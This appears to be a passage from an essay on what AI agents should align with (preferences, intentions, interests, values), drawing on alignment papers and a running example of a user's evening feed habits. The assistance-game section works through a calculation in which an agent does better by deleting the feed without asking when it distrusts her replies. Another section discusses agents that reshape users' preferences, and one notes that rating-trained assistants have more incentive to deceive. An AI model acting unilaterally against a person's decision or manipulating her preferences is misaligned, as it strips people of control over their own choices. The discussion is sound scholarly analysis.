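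The 20 people in the final sample each assembled a feed for a fictional user. Their feeds resembled a ranking by popularity less than random feeds did. But Kim and colleagues ranked the comparison feed by how many people had reacted to each post on Facebook, not by what the participants had clicked on. Someone who designs a feed for a stranger is also partly judging what people *ought* to read. In Sagoff's terms, the participants may have been answering as citizens, so their choices are weak evidence about what would make them better off.

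Other experiments suggest that companies needn't always choose between the two measures:

- *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a seven-day test on 5.1 per cent of a short-video platform's main traffic. Training the system on satisfaction questionnaires raised both reported satisfaction and watch time.
- In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed built from an interview about what they wanted 48 per cent of the time. They preferred the baseline feed 29 per cent of the time and were neutral in the rest.
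- Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes an experiment that changed the feeds of thousands of users for six months during the 2024 US presidential election. As its title indicates, polarization fell and engagement did not.

These results are encouraging for a platform worried about losing users. They are harder to interpret as evidence about welfare, because longer viewing counts as a success in the first experiment. Even if Tess says she is satisfied and watches for an extra half hour, she might have been better off reading.

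### Six things an agent could aim at

Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argues that researchers often run together several different targets. The table applies the six he distinguishes to Tess's evenings.

| The agent follows | What it does for Tess | A difficulty Gabriel raises |
|---|---|---|
| Her instructions | Opens whatever she names | It may take her words too literally |
| Her intentions | Opens what she meant | She may intend something harmful or misinformed |
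| Her revealed preferences | Opens the feed | People often choose what is bad for them |
| Her informed preferences | Opens what she would want if informed and rational | Informed people can still want to harm themselves or others |
| Her interests | Opens whatever is better for her | What is in her interest may be wrong |
| Values | Does what it morally ought to do | People disagree about values |

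Revealed preferences also adapt to circumstances. Gabriel quotes Sen's observation that people who have had hard lives with few opportunities may come to accept having little. An agent that learned from their choices would infer that they need little and keep giving them little.

Aiming at people's interests avoids many of these problems, but it requires a view about what is good for people. Gabriel thinks people disagree fairly little about this, since most accept that health, security, education and relationships matter. Hausman makes a similar point in defending the use of preferences as evidence of welfare. This agreement helps when an agent is choosing between clean and dirty water, but it helps less with Tess, because the feed and the book are both leisure and she isn't short of either.

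Gabriel favours aligning agents with values, partly because a moral principle can combine several of the other targets. For example, an agent might follow Tess's instructions unless doing so would harm someone else. He wants developers to look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse, rather than wait for the true moral theory.

He also argues that developers can't avoid this work by having an agent learn values from data. They would still have to decide whose behaviour it should learn from, and whether to leave out people who behave badly. This seems right, and it applies even to a single person. In Tess's case, the developers have to decide whether the agent should learn from her behaviour on weekday evenings or on Sunday mornings.

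### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target except in narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade price against quality on a single scale. They point out that developers ask raters which of a chatbot's answers is more helpful, harmless or truthful, so the raters usually aren't reporting preferences about their own lives. A rater who picks the clearer explanation of a tax form is judging that it is good *as an explanation*, and may have no personal use for it.

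They conclude that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role. For a general assistant, they sketch an ideal with four parts:

1. It doesn't assume that it knows what the person prefers or values.
2. It recognises that some choices are hard, and helps the person to make them without pretending to know which option is best.
3. It respects her values, which can take priority over her immediate requests, and lets them develop without manipulating her.
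4. It respects other people's values, and may refuse to help her harm someone.

An assistant of this kind might point out to Tess that what she does in the evenings doesn't match her Sunday answers, and offer to hide the feed after nine o'clock. It could behave well without settling what her welfare consists in. Librarians and accountants do this every day, which counts strongly in favour of the proposal. But the third standard isn't neutral between theories of welfare, because giving her values priority over her immediate requests will usually mean trusting her Sunday answers over her evening choices.

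The standards also protect Tess from an agent that changes what she wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences while interacting with AI systems. If we judge an agent only by whether it satisfies expressed preferences, we can't distinguish an agent that respects people's preferences from one that has shaped them to suit itself. Suppose the feed gradually persuades Tess that reading is for snobs. Her Sunday answers will come to match what she does in the evenings, and the agent will score well on both. This resembles Parfit's drug proposal, which was to create a strong desire and then keep it satisfied.

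Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards. *Position* (2026) objects that people with bad values would bring them to the negotiation, which might then legitimise those values. It argues instead for a non-negotiable, objective floor that would exclude many preferences people actually have. This would deal with cruel preferences, but the people who drew up the floor would also have to decide whether to exclude Tess's feed and Agnes's refusal of painkillers. These are harmless to others, so it is much less obvious that an objective floor should exclude them.

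### Richer models of value

In December 2025, Edelman and colleagues proposed replacing preferences with *thick models of value*. They object that a preference ordering does not separate a person's values from her addictions, her impulses and pressure from other people. Economists have tried to filter out such influences, for example by counting only fully informed choices, but they then face Fumagalli's problem of saying which information matters without making a value judgement.

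They are equally critical of principles written in ordinary language. Suppose a developer instructs a chatbot to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The chatbot could reasonably interpret "helpful" as giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas and leaving the answers to the student.

A thick model restricts what can count as a value, roughly as a grammar restricts what can count as a sentence. One method, *moral graph elicitation*, uses a language model to interview people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interview is meant to get past slogans like "pro-life" and "pro-choice" to what people would consider when deciding what to say to her, such as whether the advice was kind or supportive. It records only criteria that people care about for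 their own sake, not just as a means to something else.

If an agent interviewed Tess in this way, she might say that a good evening is one in which she gets absorbed in somebody else's world. This answer would be more useful than the number 2.20 because it would give the agent a reason for her ranking, and the agent could apply that reason to options she had never considered, such as an audiobook for evenings when she is too tired to read.

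But a grammar can't determine which well-formed values are correct. Agnes thinks bearing pain is noble and values it for its own sake, so her belief has the right form. Some of the models that Edelman and colleagues discuss also test whether a new value improves on an old one, for instance by correcting an error or omission. Agnes could pass that test too if she thinks her earlier concern for comfort left out nobility. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

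In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79 per cent didn't define or describe values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91 per cent didn't identify whose values they meant. Some of this emphasis on preferences was predictable, because they found the papers by following citations of four influential works, most of which were about training models on human preferences. The annotators agreed on whether a description of values was thick or thin for only about half of the papers.

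Smart and colleagues recommend that researchers draw on anthropology, especially David Graeber, who described value as the way people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves. On this approach, we would find out why Nadia helps her brother by studying what keeping one's word means in her family and community. That would correct the calendar agent's mistake about her Saturdays and give us a better description of her values, but we would still have to work out whether acting on them was good for her.

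### Keeping the agent uncertain

Defenders of the preference-based approach can reply that the trouble comes from agents that are too sure of what they have inferred. In an *assistance game*, a person and an agent cooperate to achieve the person's objective, which the agent doesn't know at first. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), the agent stays uncertain about what the person values and treats her behaviour as evidence of it. It also has a reason to let her switch it off, because her decision to do so is further evidence.

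An example shows how this works. An agent is considering whether to delete the feed from Tess's phone. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that this would be good for her, with a value of +2, and a 40 per cent chance that it would be bad, with a value of −1. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is:

(0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × −1) = 0.8

If it asks first, and Tess stops it exactly when deleting the feed would be bad for her, the expected value is:

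(0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 0) = 1.2

The agent does better by asking. But suppose it believes that her reply depends on how strong her craving is, so that she says no half the time whether or not deleting the feed would be good for her. Asking is then worth only half of 0.8, or 0.4, and the agent does better by deleting the feed without asking. The argument for deferring to people therefore works only if the agent is confident enough in their judgement. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets up a version in which the agent has to infer both a person's tastes and how rational she is.

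A more basic difficulty is that further observation may not reduce the uncertainty that matters. The agent might consider two hypotheses about Tess:

- Her evenings reveal what is good for her, and on Sundays she says what she thinks she ought to say.
- Her Sunday answers reveal what is good for her, and her evenings are compulsive.

Both hypotheses predict that she will open the feed on 80 per cent of evenings and choose the book in 90 per cent of her answers. Evidence should make an agent more confident in one hypothesis only if the evidence is more likely under that hypothesis than under the other. So an agent that starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of one half will still do so after a thousand evenings and a thousand Sundays.

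The agent could look for other evidence, such as whether Tess regrets her evenings or pays for an app that blocks the feed. But regret helps only if the designers have already told the agent that regret is a sign of something bad for her, and that isn't always true, since the man with the strict religious upbringing also regrets his innocent pleasures.

Much of the research on assistance games sets this problem aside. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies games in which the person already knows her objective. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), an assistant helps someone build a particular structure, and the paper does not consider whether having it would be good for her. It does make a fair case that such an assistant has less incentive to deceive than one trained on ratings, because the assistant's success depends on the person's actual goal and not on her approval. *Provably Optimal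 Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows a person's preferences to change over time, but fixes all the changes before the game begins. This excludes assistants that influence her preferences during the game, and the paper proves fundamental limits on learning to assist in a more adaptive setting.

Even so, the uncertain agent is better than the one that gave Tess her feed every night. It keeps asking and avoids steps that are hard to undo, so its mistakes are easier to correct. But it can't learn from her behaviour alone how that behaviour relates to her good. Someone has to supply an assumption about that, or at least the range of assumptions the agent considers.

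### Who makes the value judgements?

On a platform that ranks by engagement, engineers decide which behaviour counts as a sign of wanting. Milli and colleagues report that in 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. A person may linger on a tweet because she loves it or because it has made her furious.

When developers train a model on ratings, the raters and whoever writes their instructions make the judgements. The researchers who trained a version of GPT-3 this way acknowledged, in a passage that Smart and colleagues quote, that they had aligned it with the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their own labellers and researchers.

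The leading developers now also use long written documents. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that the company's model, Claude, uses its constitution to produce training material, including example conversations and rankings of possible responses. These rankings serve a similar purpose to the raters' comparisons, but a model produces them by applying a document. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, describes the constitution as relying mainly on principles rather than rigid rules, with a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons.

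This gives the people who write the document a great deal of influence. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) credits a small group of named people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors. The text consists largely of principles, so the model's rankings of responses also depend heavily on how it interprets them. If it misinterprets what respecting someone's long-term interests involves, it could pass the error on to the models that learn from its rankings. A written principle is at least easier to criticise than a reward function, since anyone can read it and object.

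OpenAI leaves more of the judgements to the people who use its models. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue independently. OpenAI wants them to follow a chain of command made up of its written specification and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. In Gabriel's terms, this comes closest to following people's instructions and intentions, within limits that the company sets.

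OpenAI has also measured how well its models comply with the specification. Compliance rose from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87 per cent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These scores measure whether a model does what the document requires, not whether it does what is good for the user. If Tess asks for her feed every evening, a model could comply perfectly by opening it, even if that is bad for her.
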